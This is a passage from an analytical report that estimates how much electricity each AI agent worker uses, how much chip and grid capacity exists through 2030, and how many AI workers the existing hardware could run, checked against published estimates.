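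Heavy users have also estimated how much electricity their own agents use. Couch's estimate is 1.3 kilowatt-hours on a median working day. Zeke Hausfather, a climate researcher at the payments company Stripe, reported his in The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. He counted 3.2 billion tokens over eight weeks and estimated that they took 170 kilowatt-hours, or about 3 kilowatt-hours a day, with a daily range of 1.2 to 5.9. Bahi's figure of 2.15 kilowatt-hours for a developer's day is just the midpoint of Couch's and Hausfather's figures.

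Couch's agents use an average of about 160 watts over eight hours, and Hausfather's use about 375. Each figure covers all the agents that one person directs. The power per AI worker depends on how much human work those agents do, which neither Couch nor Hausfather measured. It would be a third of these figures if the agents do the work of three people, and double if they do half of one person's work.

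### A direct measurement

*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon et al., 2026) measured the electricity that AI agents used on professional work and compared the agents' results with those of human experts. The 220 tasks came from GDPval, a collection of professional assignments published by OpenAI, and covered 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and film editors, with five for each. Each task requires a finished product, such as a spreadsheet, a presentation or a piece of code. An expert had already done each task without AI and recorded the time it took.

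The researchers tested five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In the main comparison, each model ran on a server with eight AI chips and worked on 20 tasks at a time, using a terminal and a file editor. Software recorded the energy used by the AI chips, the ordinary processors and the memory until the last task in the batch ended. The researchers divided the energy at each moment among the tasks still running and counted the energy of failed tasks in full.

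Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a Google model, then compared each result with the expert's, with no indication of which was which. If the AI's result won or tied, the researchers credited the AI with the expert's working time minus its own running time. If it lost, it received no credit.

GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, produced the most valuable work of the five. On average, it used 0.430 megajoules (119 watt-hours) per task and saved 1.64 hours of expert time. That is about 73 watt-hours per hour saved, so an AI worker that saves one hour of expert time every hour draws about 73 watts. The time saved is what remains after subtracting the AI's running time. Without that subtraction, the power figure would be roughly a tenth lower.

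The average task took GLM 5.2 about 23 minutes, so each running copy drew about 315 watts, considerably more than 73. But each copy also worked more than four times as fast as an expert, even counting failed tasks.

| Model | Energy per task | Expert time saved per task | Energy per hour saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 119 Wh | 1.64 hours | 73 Wh |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 143 Wh | 1.25 hours | 114 Wh |
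| GPT-OSS 120B | 38 Wh | 0.87 hours | 44 Wh |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 29 Wh | 0.85 hours | 34 Wh |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27 Wh | 1.05 hours | 26 Wh |

Energy use depended heavily on the hardware. On eight H100 chips, Qwen3.6-27B used 114 watt-hours per hour saved, compared with 38 on one H100 and 24 on one B200, a newer chip. The eight H100s finished only 22% sooner than the single H100.

Electricity use also varied by type of work. GLM 5.2 used about 38 watt-hours per hour saved on software development and 185 on legal work. It used around 1,500 on the work of office staff supervisors, because it succeeded at only one of the five tasks. With so few tasks per occupation, these differences are only a rough guide.

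### What the measurement leaves out

Many professionals already use AI, so experts working without it may be too easy a comparison. Zeinali and colleagues also had results from experts who had used Claude. These experts took about 23% less time than unassisted experts, and GLM 5.2 matched their work only about half as often. Compared with them, GLM 5.2 saved 65% less time per joule, which raises the energy needed to save an hour to about 210 watt-hours.

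The AI judge is another weakness. Human experts agreed with it on 23 of the 32 comparisons they reviewed. Its errors could go in either direction, but a judge that rates AI work too highly would make the AI workers look more efficient than they are.

GLM 5.2 failed about four tasks in ten by the judge's standard. The measurement includes the electricity used on those failures, but not the time a person would need to spot them and redo the work. *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026) shows that counting completed tasks can understate the energy needed for each success. In its tests, Mistral Small 24B completed every task but succeeded at only 76%, so its energy per completed task was about a quarter lower than its energy per successful one.

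Requiring consistent quality raises the energy use much further. Zeinali and colleagues ran GLM 5.2 four times on each task. If a task counts only when the model matches an AI-assisted expert in at least three of the four runs, it uses about 2.8 kilowatt-hours per hour saved. This is a harsh test, because it includes the energy for all four runs but counts the time saved only once. But an employer who needs dependable work may have to pay for repeated runs like these.

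The tests also didn't include any of the leading commercial models. Bahi notes that no provider has published measurements of the energy such models use when working as agents. Those models may be larger and use more energy per token, but they may also fail less often or need fewer steps. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

It is easier to correct for the parts of the facility that the researchers didn't meter. In the Blackwell test, the AI chips, ordinary processors and memory took about 81% of the server's power. Bahi found published estimates that whole facilities use 1.09 to 1.27 times as much power as their servers. If both figures apply here, the 73 watts metered becomes about 100 to 115 watts for the whole facility. The same correction brings the figure from the comparison with AI-assisted experts to around 300 watts.

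### An estimate from prices

Token prices usually have to cover the electricity used to produce the tokens, so they offer another way to estimate energy use. One model from 2026, which uses the central values below, starts with what a customer pays for a workday's tokens, takes the share the provider spends on running the AI, and then takes the share of that spent on electricity.

| Input | Central value | Result per workday |
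|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 12 million | 12 million tokens |
| Average price | $1.40 per million | $16.80 paid by the customer |
| Share spent on running the model | 60% | $10.08 |
| Electricity's share of that cost | 12% | $1.21 |
| Electricity price | $0.06 per kWh | 20 kWh |

Twenty kilowatt-hours over eight hours is 2.5 kilowatts, more than thirty times the metered 73 watts. The model's inputs are very uncertain, ranging from half a million to 70 million tokens per workday and from $0.05 to $9 per million tokens.

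The two estimates give similar costs. Zeinali and colleagues estimate that running GLM 5.2 costs $1.92 per task, based on Amazon's rental price for such a server. That is $1.17 per expert hour saved, compared with the $1.26 per hour of work that the provider spends in the price-based model. Nearly all of the gap in electricity use comes from the share of cost that goes to electricity. At $0.06 per kilowatt-hour, GLM 5.2 used less than one cent of electricity per task, or 0.4% of the cost, versus 12% in the price-based model.

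For a large AI company, electricity's share of costs is probably between the two. Amazon's rental price of about $63 an hour for eight chips includes its profit and is well above what it costs to own and run them, so electricity would be a larger share of an owner's costs than of a renter's.

But a 12% share looks too high if electricity costs $0.06 per kilowatt-hour. One of the main sources for that share is an estimate for a one-gigawatt data centre that costs $35 billion to build and uses $1.3 billion of electricity a year, or about $0.15 per kilowatt-hour at full power. The price-based model converts electricity spending back into energy at $0.06, so its energy estimate is 2.5 times too high. At $0.15 throughout, a workday takes about 8 kilowatt-hours, or 1 kilowatt while working.

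This corrected figure and the metered one after overhead still differ by a factor of about ten. Part of the gap may be a real difference in electricity use, if commercial models are larger than GLM 5.2 and the work behind the token count was harder than GDPval's tasks. Providers also pay for chips that sit idle at quiet times, which cost nearly as much as busy ones but draw less power. Some providers rent their chips from cloud companies, so part of their spending goes to those companies' profits.

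Couch's estimates provide a rough check on the price-based model. They come to about 75 watt-hours per dollar of tokens, so the same $16.80 workday would use about 1.3 kilowatt-hours, or 160 watts. The price-based model implies 1,200 watt-hours per dollar. When Couch wrote in January 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about $10 billion a year, so at that rate serving its customers would have taken about 1.4 gigawatts. Couch cites estimates that Anthropic's data centres had a capacity of more than one gigawatt, and that more than 80 megawatts of it went to inference. Both figures are minimums, so they don't rule out 1.4 gigawatts, but it seems unlikely that Anthropic used that much for customers alone, in addition to training. The model's 2.5 kilowatts was therefore probably too high for the average paid use of AI at that time.

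### Comparison with the brain

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so an AI worker at 100 watts uses five times as much power and one at 2.5 kilowatts uses 125 times as much. The gap looked far wider in the 1950s, when the mathematician John von Neumann estimated that one operation in a vacuum tube used 100,000 times as much energy as one in a neuron, according to Litowitz and colleagues.

The brain also uses power during sleep, evenings and holidays, while an AI worker can stop or move to another job. The brain of a person who works 2,000 hours a year uses about 88 watt-hours per hour worked (20 watts × 8,760 hours ÷ 2,000 hours). By that measure, an AI worker running at 100 watts is only slightly less efficient than a brain.

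If matching a person took 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain, the power needed would be in the same range as the other estimates. A GB300 would need 100 watts at its peak rate, about 330 watts at 30% utilisation and 2 kilowatts at 5%. Including the rest of the facility raises these figures to about 180 watts, 600 watts and 3.6 kilowatts. The brain figure is too uncertain for this overlap to strongly support those estimates. The calculation also assumes that 4-bit numbers are precise enough, and more precise ones would take several times the power.

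### A low and a high figure

A reasonable low estimate is **100 watts per AI worker**, or 0.8 kilowatt-hours per workday. It assumes that an efficient open model does self-contained tasks on a busy server and only has to match experts who work without AI. It includes the electricity wasted on failed tasks, but doesn't account for anyone checking the results. Smaller models did better in the tests, so 100 watts isn't a minimum.

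A reasonable high estimate is **2.5 kilowatts per AI worker**, or 20 kilowatt-hours per workday. It assumes 12 million tokens per workday at commercial prices, with electricity making up 12% of the cost of running the model. This is probably too high for the office work that agents do now. It is more plausible for harder work, much larger models, or jobs where the AI needs several attempts to be reliable. The hardest work could use even more electricity.

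Both figures include the power used by the whole facility, so the overhead factor in the population formula should be 1. They are for an AI worker while it is working. One that works around the clock would use 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day at the low figure and 60 kilowatt-hours at the high one.

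## How much power and how many chips are available

AI-focused data centres drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2025, around half a percent of the world's electricity. By December 2026 the world's AI chips could probably draw about 50 gigawatts with everything running at full load. The world already generates enough electricity for many times more chips than exist, so chips are the tighter limit globally. Power may be the tighter limit for a company opening a particular data centre, because a grid connection can take longer to get than the chips.

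### From world electricity to inference

Energy agencies measure electricity in terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, and dividing a yearly figure in TWh by 8.76 gives the average power in gigawatts.

| Layer, 2025 | TWh a year | Average GW |
|---|---|---|
| World electricity consumption | 28,600 | 3,265 |
| All data centres | 485 | 55 |
| AI-focused data centres | about 150 | about 17 |
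| Inference | about 50 to 75 | about 6 to 9 |

The world total for electricity used by customers comes from *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which collects energy statistics for governments. Power stations generate more, roughly 32,000 TWh a year or 3,650 gigawatts on average, because they use some of their own output and power lines lose some.

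The figure for all data centres comes from the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026). The IEA counts a site as AI-focused if it has large numbers of servers with accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models. It expects these sites to use about 465 TWh of electricity in 2030, more than three times what they used in 2025, so their 2025 use can't have been much above 150 TWh. That use grew by 50% in 2025, while world electricity demand grew by 3%.

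The inference figure is the least certain. Epoch AI estimated that AI power is split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference, though it put inference at 44% for OpenAI alone. The IEA writes that the balance has shifted "decisively" from training to inference but gives no percentage. If inference uses a third to a half of the 150 TWh, it uses 50 to 75 TWh. If the IEA is right, the true figure is probably near the top of that range or above it.

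### Capacity and average draw

News stories about data centres usually give their capacity, the most power a site's equipment could draw at once. By the IEA's count, the world's data centres had 114 gigawatts of installed capacity in 2025 but drew an average of 55 gigawatts, 48% of that capacity.

Part of the gap comes from spare equipment that operators install in case some of it fails. The rest comes from servers that aren't always busy. The IEA calculates a server's average draw as (maximum power − idle power) × utilisation + idle power. A hypothetical server that draws 10 kilowatts at full load and 2 kilowatts when idle, and is busy half the time, averages 6 kilowatts. The 2 kilowatts of idle power do no useful work, so even the average draw overstates how much computing goes on.

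AI sites may run closer to their limits than other data centres. The Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body cited by the IEA, found that the large cloud companies' sites it examined drew an average of 75% of their grid-connected capacity. The IEA's 48% is a different measure, because a site's grid connection may be bigger or smaller than its equipment could use. A range of 50% to 75% seems reasonable for AI sites.

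Capacity is the right figure for estimating how many AI workers could run at once, as long as there is work for all of them. Average power draw is better for estimating how much is running now. Confusing the two changes the answer by up to a factor of two.

### The installed stock of chips

AI chips differ so much in computing power that a plain count isn't very informative, so Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Nvidia's H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers. A chip with twice that peak rate counts as two. The measure ignores memory, which often limits how fast a model can generate text.

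In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI bases this estimate on company accounts, analysts' reports and news coverage for five suppliers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Because it counts chips sold, it may include some that don't yet have a building or a power supply.

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Applying that rate to the January figure gives about 35 million H100-equivalents by early December. This is an extrapolation, but sales seem consistent with it. Broadcom, Google's partner in making its AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the quarter before.

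Those 2 million were only about 800,000 physical chips, so the two counts are easy to confuse. *Weekly*, a newsletter about the chip industry, quotes a July 2026 New York Times article that puts Epoch AI's total at about 20 million AI chips. If that means physical chips, as the wording suggests, it is consistent with a larger number of H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter rose about sixfold in 2023 but has risen only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect customers waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

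Estimates of the power these chips need depend on what they include. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives over 10 gigawatts for the January stock. That figure seems to cover only the chips. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to get the power of the whole facility, and in the same month it compared the world's AI capacity with New York State's peak demand of about 31 gigawatts. So the January stock probably needed 25 to 30 gigawatts. The multiplier may be too high, since the GB300 racks in the previous section needed only 1.8 times the power of their chips. Using 1.8 would bring the total closer to 20 gigawatts.

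AI sites probably had about 50 gigawatts of power capacity by December 2026. Epoch AI estimates that chips do 26% to 40% more computing per watt each year, so 2.6 times the computing needs about twice the power. The 50 gigawatts works out at roughly 1.4 kilowatts per H100-equivalent for the whole facility. If AI sites run at 50% to 75% of capacity, they now draw 25 to 38 gigawatts on average, well above the 2025 figure.

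Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists 86 sites that together hold an estimated 44% of that computing. The power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

### Why chips run out before electricity does

The world's present electricity use could power about 2.3 billion H100-equivalents at 1.4 kilowatts each, more than 60 times the number that exist. The IEA forecasts that world consumption will rise by about 1,100 TWh a year to 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. That adds 126 gigawatts each year, enough for 90 million H100-equivalents, or more than twice the number that exist. Solar panels alone provide over half of the increase.

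AI can't yet use anything like that much. The IEA cites analysts who estimate that the world's factories make enough high-end memory for at most 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year until the end of 2027. Cooling and power conversion would bring this to about 30 gigawatts. A year's worth of new servers would use about 260 TWh, a quarter of the growth in world electricity, if they ran at full capacity all year. At 48% of capacity, the average for data centres, they would use about 125 TWh.

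Utilities are adding that supply for factories, electric cars and air conditioning, so AI companies have to compete for it. They can afford to pay more than almost anyone else because electricity costs little compared with their data centres. The IEA estimates that a cutting-edge AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt to build and equip. The electricity to run one kilowatt all year costs about $530 at $0.06 per kilowatt-hour.

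If AI's power capacity kept doubling every year, it would go from 50 gigawatts to 400 by the end of 2029, or about 12% of the electricity the world uses now. At that pace, electricity would become a serious limit worldwide quite soon. But the pace probably can't last through 2029, given how slowly several parts of the supply chain are growing.

### What slows the building

A data centre takes one or two years to build. Much of what it depends on takes longer.

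Data centre construction could slow if lenders lose confidence, even with plenty of chips and power available. The IEA's forecast implies $3.9 trillion of investment in data centres between 2026 and 2030. The leading cloud companies planned to spend $715 billion in 2026, which would use up almost all the cash their businesses generate, so they have turned to borrowing. AI companies issued about $200 billion of debt in 2025.

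Data centers also need permission to be built, and residents increasingly object because of noise, water use or electricity bills. By one count that the IEA cites, 20 projects in the United States worth an estimated $98 billion were stopped or delayed in the second quarter of 2025.

Connecting to the grid is often the longest wait. The grid operator has to study whether its lines can carry the extra load and which parts need upgrading, and in many places the process takes five to ten years. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects worldwide are stuck in queues for a grid connection, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*. That total includes solar farms, wind farms and batteries as well as data centres.

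Developers will probably never build most of the projects in the queues for grid connections. In Texas, requests from large users, mostly data centres, rose from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to over 230 in January 2026, though the state's highest demand ever was 85. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

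Some companies could shorten the wait by agreeing to let the grid operator limit their power when demand is high. Grids are built for the busiest hours of the year, so they have a lot of unused capacity the rest of the time. The IEA estimates that such agreements could let 750 to 900 gigawatts of waiting projects connect, though only some of those are data centres.

Electrical equipment is scarce too. Transformers, which change the voltage of the supply, take two to three years to arrive, and large gas turbines take about five. Together, the main turbine makers can produce 50 to 60 gigawatts a year, and orders already exceed that.

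#### Generating power on site

Many American developers plan to avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating power from gas at the data centre. The IEA tracked 50 gigawatts of these projects with satellite images and found that, by February 2026, site preparation hadn't begun for three-quarters of the capacity.

On-site power also requires spare turbines and batteries. A gas turbine is available only 85% to 95% of the time, and data centre operators want power at least 99.999% of the time. A one-gigawatt site that relies on its own turbines therefore needs 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of turbine capacity. AI work also makes demand change quickly, because thousands of chips start and stop together. At one site the load jumped from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second. A typical fast-starting turbine takes about five minutes to reach full output, so batteries have to supply the difference.

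The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas plants by 2030, enough to supply 9 to 20 gigawatts of data centres. Nuclear power will supply even less by then. Data centre operators have signed conditional deals for 45 gigawatts of small reactors, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, but the first reactors should start running only around 2030.

#### Making the chips

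An accelerator needs a processor, fast memory, and packaging that joins them. Packaging was one of the main constraints in 2025, and memory had become another by early 2026. Nvidia's leading systems had less than 150 gigabytes of fast memory per processor package in 2023, and the IEA expects over 1,000 in 2027. Fast memory also takes about three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory.

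Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. A new memory factory takes about two years to open, so the memory shortage will probably last until at least late 2027. Chip factories depend on helium for cooling. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before war in the Middle East damaged its plants in 2026. Chip manufacturers have so far managed with stockpiles and other suppliers.

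For a worldwide count, memory and chip packaging matter more than the grid because they limit every AI company at once. A developer who can't get a grid connection in Virginia may find one in Texas or Norway, but building elsewhere doesn't solve a shortage of memory chips.

### Projections to 2030

The IEA bases its forecast on the number of servers that manufacturers expect to ship. It multiplies that number by the power each server draws, allows for idle time, and adds cooling and other overheads. It varies the assumptions to produce four cases.

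| Projection for 2030 | TWh a year | Average GW | Installed capacity, GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres, slow adoption | 833 | 95 | 200 |
| All data centres, high efficiency | 868 | 99 | 205 |
| All data centres, central case | 945 | 108 | 226 |
| All data centres, fast growth | 1,008 | 115 | 241 |
| AI-focused data centres, central case | 465 | 53 | not given |
| AI only, Epoch AI | not given | not given | over 100 |

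The four cases are close together in 2030 because the IEA expects equipment shortages to limit all of them. In 2035 they range from 942 to 1,637 TWh.

The IEA has since raised its central figure slightly. Its *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, projects that data centres will use roughly 1,000 TWh in 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). This is about the same as the IEA's fast-growth projection from April.

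Epoch AI extrapolated the growth in chip production and AI spending and compared the result with other forecasts. It concluded that over 100 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide is plausible by 2030, with about half of it in the United States.

The IEA forecasts an average draw of 53 gigawatts, or 465 TWh a year, while Epoch AI forecasts a capacity of over 100 gigawatts. If AI sites run at 48% to 75% of capacity, using 465 TWh a year would require 71 to 111 gigawatts of capacity, so the two forecasts are consistent if utilisation is near the low end of that range.

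Both forecasts now look somewhat low. When Epoch AI made its forecast, it put American AI capacity at 5 gigawatts and assumed that this was half the world's total. The world total has since reached about 50 gigawatts. Adding 30 gigawatts a year, the most that memory production allows through 2027, would take it past 100 gigawatts in 2028. The IEA expects annual accelerator shipments to rise only 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030, while Broadcom's shipments rose by about 65% in a single quarter. Broadcom is only one supplier, and its growth may not last. The IEA could also still be right if investment falls. But 100 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030 seems more cautious than ambitious.

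### How much of the grid a government could divert

In a war or a race to build stronger AI, a government might give AI more of the available electricity. Governments sometimes restrict electricity and fuel use. When the war in the Middle East disrupted gas supplies in 2026, some regions took emergency measures to curb energy use, according to the IEA.

The easiest step would be to run existing chips harder. If today's 50 gigawatts of AI capacity draws 25 to 38 gigawatts on average, running it at full power would take another 12 to 25 gigawatts, less than 1% of world electricity. Companies could also move chips from training to inference, which would take no extra power.

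After that, any more power would have to come from other users. Ordinary data centres drew about 38 gigawatts in 2025, and they already have grid connections. But they handle payments, hospital records and most of the internet, and many lack the liquid cooling that dense AI servers need. Heavy industry is probably a better source. Aluminium smelters use roughly 1,000 TWh a year, or about 115 gigawatts, often at sites with large grid connections. Closing them would soon cause shortages of metal for cars, aircraft and power lines.

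| Share of world electricity | Average GW | H100-equivalents it could run | Comparable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33 | 23 million | New York State at its peak |
| 5% | 163 | 117 million | All aluminium smelters and nearly all data centres |
| 10% | 327 | 233 million | About two and a half years of growth in world demand |

A share of 5% would be painful but seems possible for a determined group of governments, especially if some of it came from new supply. At 10%, they would probably have to ration households or close several major industries. A single country would have less to divert. The electricity also has to be near the data centres, so power freed by closing a smelter in Iceland can't run chips in Texas.

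The supply of chips would still be the limit. Adding the 277 gigawatts needed to go from 50 to 327 would take about nine years at 30 gigawatts a year and cost $11 trillion to $14 trillion at the IEA's price per kilowatt. A government could pay for more memory factories, but they would take about two years to open. In a crisis lasting months, taking more electricity from other users would add very little AI beyond what the existing chips can run.

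## The size of the AI population: published estimates and a calculation

The AI chips in place at the end of 2026 could probably run between 7 million and 250 million AI workers at once, on tasks that models can already do. The range is wide because one worker may draw 100 watts or 2.5 kilowatts. Published estimates range from a few hundred workers to several billion, but they cover different computers in different years, and some are based on eight-hour workdays rather than the number of workers running at the same moment.

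### From gigawatts to workers

A gigawatt runs 10 million AI workers at once if each uses 100 watts, or 400,000 if each uses 2.5 kilowatts. Both wattages include cooling and the rest of the facility. The number of full-time equivalents (FTE) is 4.38 times higher because an AI worker can run every hour of the year.

| Power supply | Average GW | Workers at 100 W | FTE at 100 W | Workers at 2.5 kW | FTE at 2.5 kW |
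|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All electricity generated | 3,650 | 36 billion | 160 billion | 1.5 billion | 6.4 billion |
| All data centres, 2030 | 108 | 1.1 billion | 4.7 billion | 43 million | 190 million |
| All data centres, 2025 | 55 | 550 million | 2.4 billion | 22 million | 96 million |
| AI-focused data centres, 2025 | 17 | 170 million | 740 million | 7 million | 30 million |
| Inference, 2025 | 6 to 9 | 60 to 90 million | 260 to 390 million | 2.4 to 3.6 million | 11 to 16 million |

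The figure in the top row is based on every power station on Earth supplying only AI. Counting only the electricity that reaches customers would lower that figure by about a tenth.

Most data centre power in 2025 went to ordinary computing, such as payments and video. AI sites used less than a third of it, and perhaps a third to a half of that went to inference. Counting only the power used for inference reduces the 2025 figure from 550 million workers to between 60 and 90 million, or from 22 million to about 3 million at the higher power per worker.

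The 2030 figure shrinks in the same way. If AI sites draw 53 gigawatts, as the IEA expects, and half of that goes to inference, they could run about 265 million AI workers or about 11 million, depending on how much power each one uses. This assumes that each worker will use as much power in 2030 as it does now, which is probably too pessimistic.

### What the existing chips can run

By December 2026 the world had about 35 million H100-equivalents, which need about 50 gigawatts at full load, or 1.4 kilowatts each. If a worker needs 100 watts, one H100-equivalent can run 14 workers. All the AI chips together could then run about 500 million workers if every chip were used for inference, or 170 to 250 million if a third to a half were. If a worker needs 2.5 kilowatts, one H100-equivalent can run about 0.56 of a worker, and the totals are about 20 million with every chip on inference and 7 to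 10 million with a third to a half.

More electricity wouldn't raise these numbers, because chips are the tighter limit.

Counting FLOP instead of power gives a similar number of workers per chip. A workday of office tasks took about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP for a model with 100 billion active parameters, which averages 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s over eight hours. An H100 at 10% utilisation delivers about 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, enough for 19 such workers. At the highest estimate for GPT-5 on software tasks, 4.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per workday, the same chip could run only about one. This calculation isn't fully independent of the 2.5-kilowatt figure, because both start from a token count.

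These totals are for chips running at full load. AI sites probably draw 50% to 75% of their capacity on average, so at today's level of use the totals would be a quarter to a half lower. Many of the chips also do other work. AI 2027 estimated that in 2024 Google and Meta used only about 30% of their AI chips to develop advanced AI, and most of the rest for recommendation systems. Those chips could run AI workers instead, but the companies would have to give up some of their current revenue.

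### Estimates based on the brain

In *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?*, Grace (2016) divided the computing power of all the world's computers by that of a brain. Grace put the world total at 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> to 1.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. Published estimates of a brain's computing power ranged from 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s, with a median of 10<sup>18</sup>.

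The world's computers could have run 200 to 1,500 brains at the median estimate of the computing a brain requires, 7 to 50 million at the lowest estimate, and less than one at the highest. At Carlsmith's later estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, they could have run 200,000 to 1.5 million. The caption of Grace's graph swaps two labels, calling the larger hardware total "low" and the smaller one "high".

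In Grace's main projection, the world's hardware grew by 25% a year. AI chips alone now have a combined peak of about 7 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations per second, which implies growth of roughly 50% to 80% a year since 2016. The comparison is loose because today's total counts 8-bit operations, which are simpler than the ones Grace meant.

Sharma estimated that the data centres of 2024 could support 10<sup>5</sup> to 10<sup>7</sup> brain-equivalents. The low end should be lower, because Sharma's inputs give 1.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> to 1.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s of AI computing, and dividing that by the full range of 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s for a brain gives 18,000 to 11 million brain-equivalents.

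Sharma also calculated that all the energy humanity uses, including fuel for cars and furnaces, could support about 2 billion brain-equivalents. That is far fewer than the 36 billion workers in the table above, even though the calculation starts from more than five times as much power, because Sharma's central assumptions imply 10,000 watts per brain.

### Estimates based on the chips that trained the model

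Several researchers have asked how many copies a developer could run on the chips it used for training. Tom Davidson's estimate for GPT-4 has four steps:

1. Training GPT-4 took about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP over 115 days, so the chips delivered 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s.
2. A model trained with that much computation would ideally have about 500 billion parameters, so each token takes 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP.
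3. The chips could therefore produce 3 million tokens a second.
4. At 10 tokens a second per copy, they could run 300,000 copies.

Davidson describes the rate both as 10 words a second and as 10 tokens a second. Ten words are about 13 tokens, so using the rate in words lowers the count to 225,000. The estimate also assumes that chips are as efficient at generating text as at training. They are usually less efficient at generating text, so the true number could be several times smaller.

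Davidson expected each new generation to have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data. Training would then take 100 times as much computation, while generating each token would take ten times as much. A developer that trained each generation in the same number of days could therefore run ten times as many copies each time, reaching 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6.

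Davidson also gives a much larger figure, 3 trillion AI researchers, for a hypothetical year in which the world performs 10<sup>37</sup> FLOP. All of today's AI chips together, running at their peak rate, would need over 4 million years to perform that many operations.

Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested a population of perhaps 100 million human-equivalents. He expected the price per token to stay roughly flat as models improved, since GPT-4 cost less per token than GPT-3 did at its release. He also assumed that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute. That is one-eighth of Davidson's rate, so the same chips count as eight times as many workers.

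Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in 2024 of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by about 2027. He expected millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, equivalent to at least 10 million human workers and perhaps several hundred million. The speed comes from models reading a 500-word page in a couple of seconds and writing one in about 20 seconds. A person takes about two minutes to read a page that long and ten to type one, so Amodei's range is about right for reading and typing. It may be too high for finished work, which often requires several attempts.

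#### Four methods and a misprinted formula

A 2024 calculation used four methods to estimate how many human-level AIs a single developer could run. For 2030, the estimates range from about 8,000 to 6 billion.

| Method | Computation for one worker | Workers in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per token rises in step with training | 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s | 7,800 to 90,000 |
| One worker needs as much as a brain | 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s | 22 million |
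| Chips run a model 100 times the size of GPT-4 | 0.5 to 5 H100-equivalents | 20 to 225 million |
| Cost per token stays flat | about 4 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s | 6.1 billion |

Every method except the chip method starts from a 100-day training run of about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, so these methods assume almost the same amount of hardware. Nearly all of the difference between their estimates comes from how much computation they assume one worker needs.

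The calculation then corrects for models that use more tokens than a person would. It gives such a model a score for capability per token, so that a model needing ten times as many tokens scores 0.1. But the printed formula divides by this score, which would mean that a model needing ten times as many tokens could fill ten times as many jobs. The formula should multiply:

workers = computation available × capability per token ÷ computation per worker

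The calculation's table of corrected results does multiply by the score, so at a score of 0.001, for example, the chip method's 49.5 million workers become 49,500. But the table is supposed to use human reading speed throughout, and its flat-cost column uses Davidson's faster rate, so the figures in that column should be about 2.5 times higher. Two of the yearly tables also skip 2033, so their figures for 2034 and 2035 belong to 2033 and 2034.

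The calculation's final averages are hard to interpret. The average across all years and methods is 2.8 billion, or 61 million without the ten highest and ten lowest results. The calculation then multiplies these averages by 24 to account for work without sleep, four developers and a switch of training chips to inference, which raises them to 67 billion and 1.5 billion. The flat-cost results for the 2030s dominate the larger average. The chip method also already assumes that all of the developer's chips run inference, so the multiplier for switching training chips to inference counts those chips twice.

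#### A million fast copies

AI 2027 describes a million AI copies running at 50 times human speed, equivalent to 50 million workers. These copies would use 6% of the leading developer's computing power at the end of 2027.

The forecast's detailed table supports a smaller number. For the last quarter of 2027, it lists 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second each, or 258 million tokens a second. A million copies at 500 words a second would produce about 670 million tokens a second. At ten words a second per person, the output in the table equals that of 19 million workers.

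Even 19 million is optimistic by today's hardware standards. The 6% share amounts to a million H100-equivalents, each projected to need 550 watts by then. Split among 19 million workers, that is about 28 watts each. Split among 50 million, it is only 11 watts each, about half of what a brain uses. The forecast assumes chips designed for inference and very fast progress in making models smaller.

It keeps the share at 6% because more AI researchers would be of little use without chips for their experiments. In the same quarter, experiments take 35% of the developer's computing.

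### Estimates based on today's models

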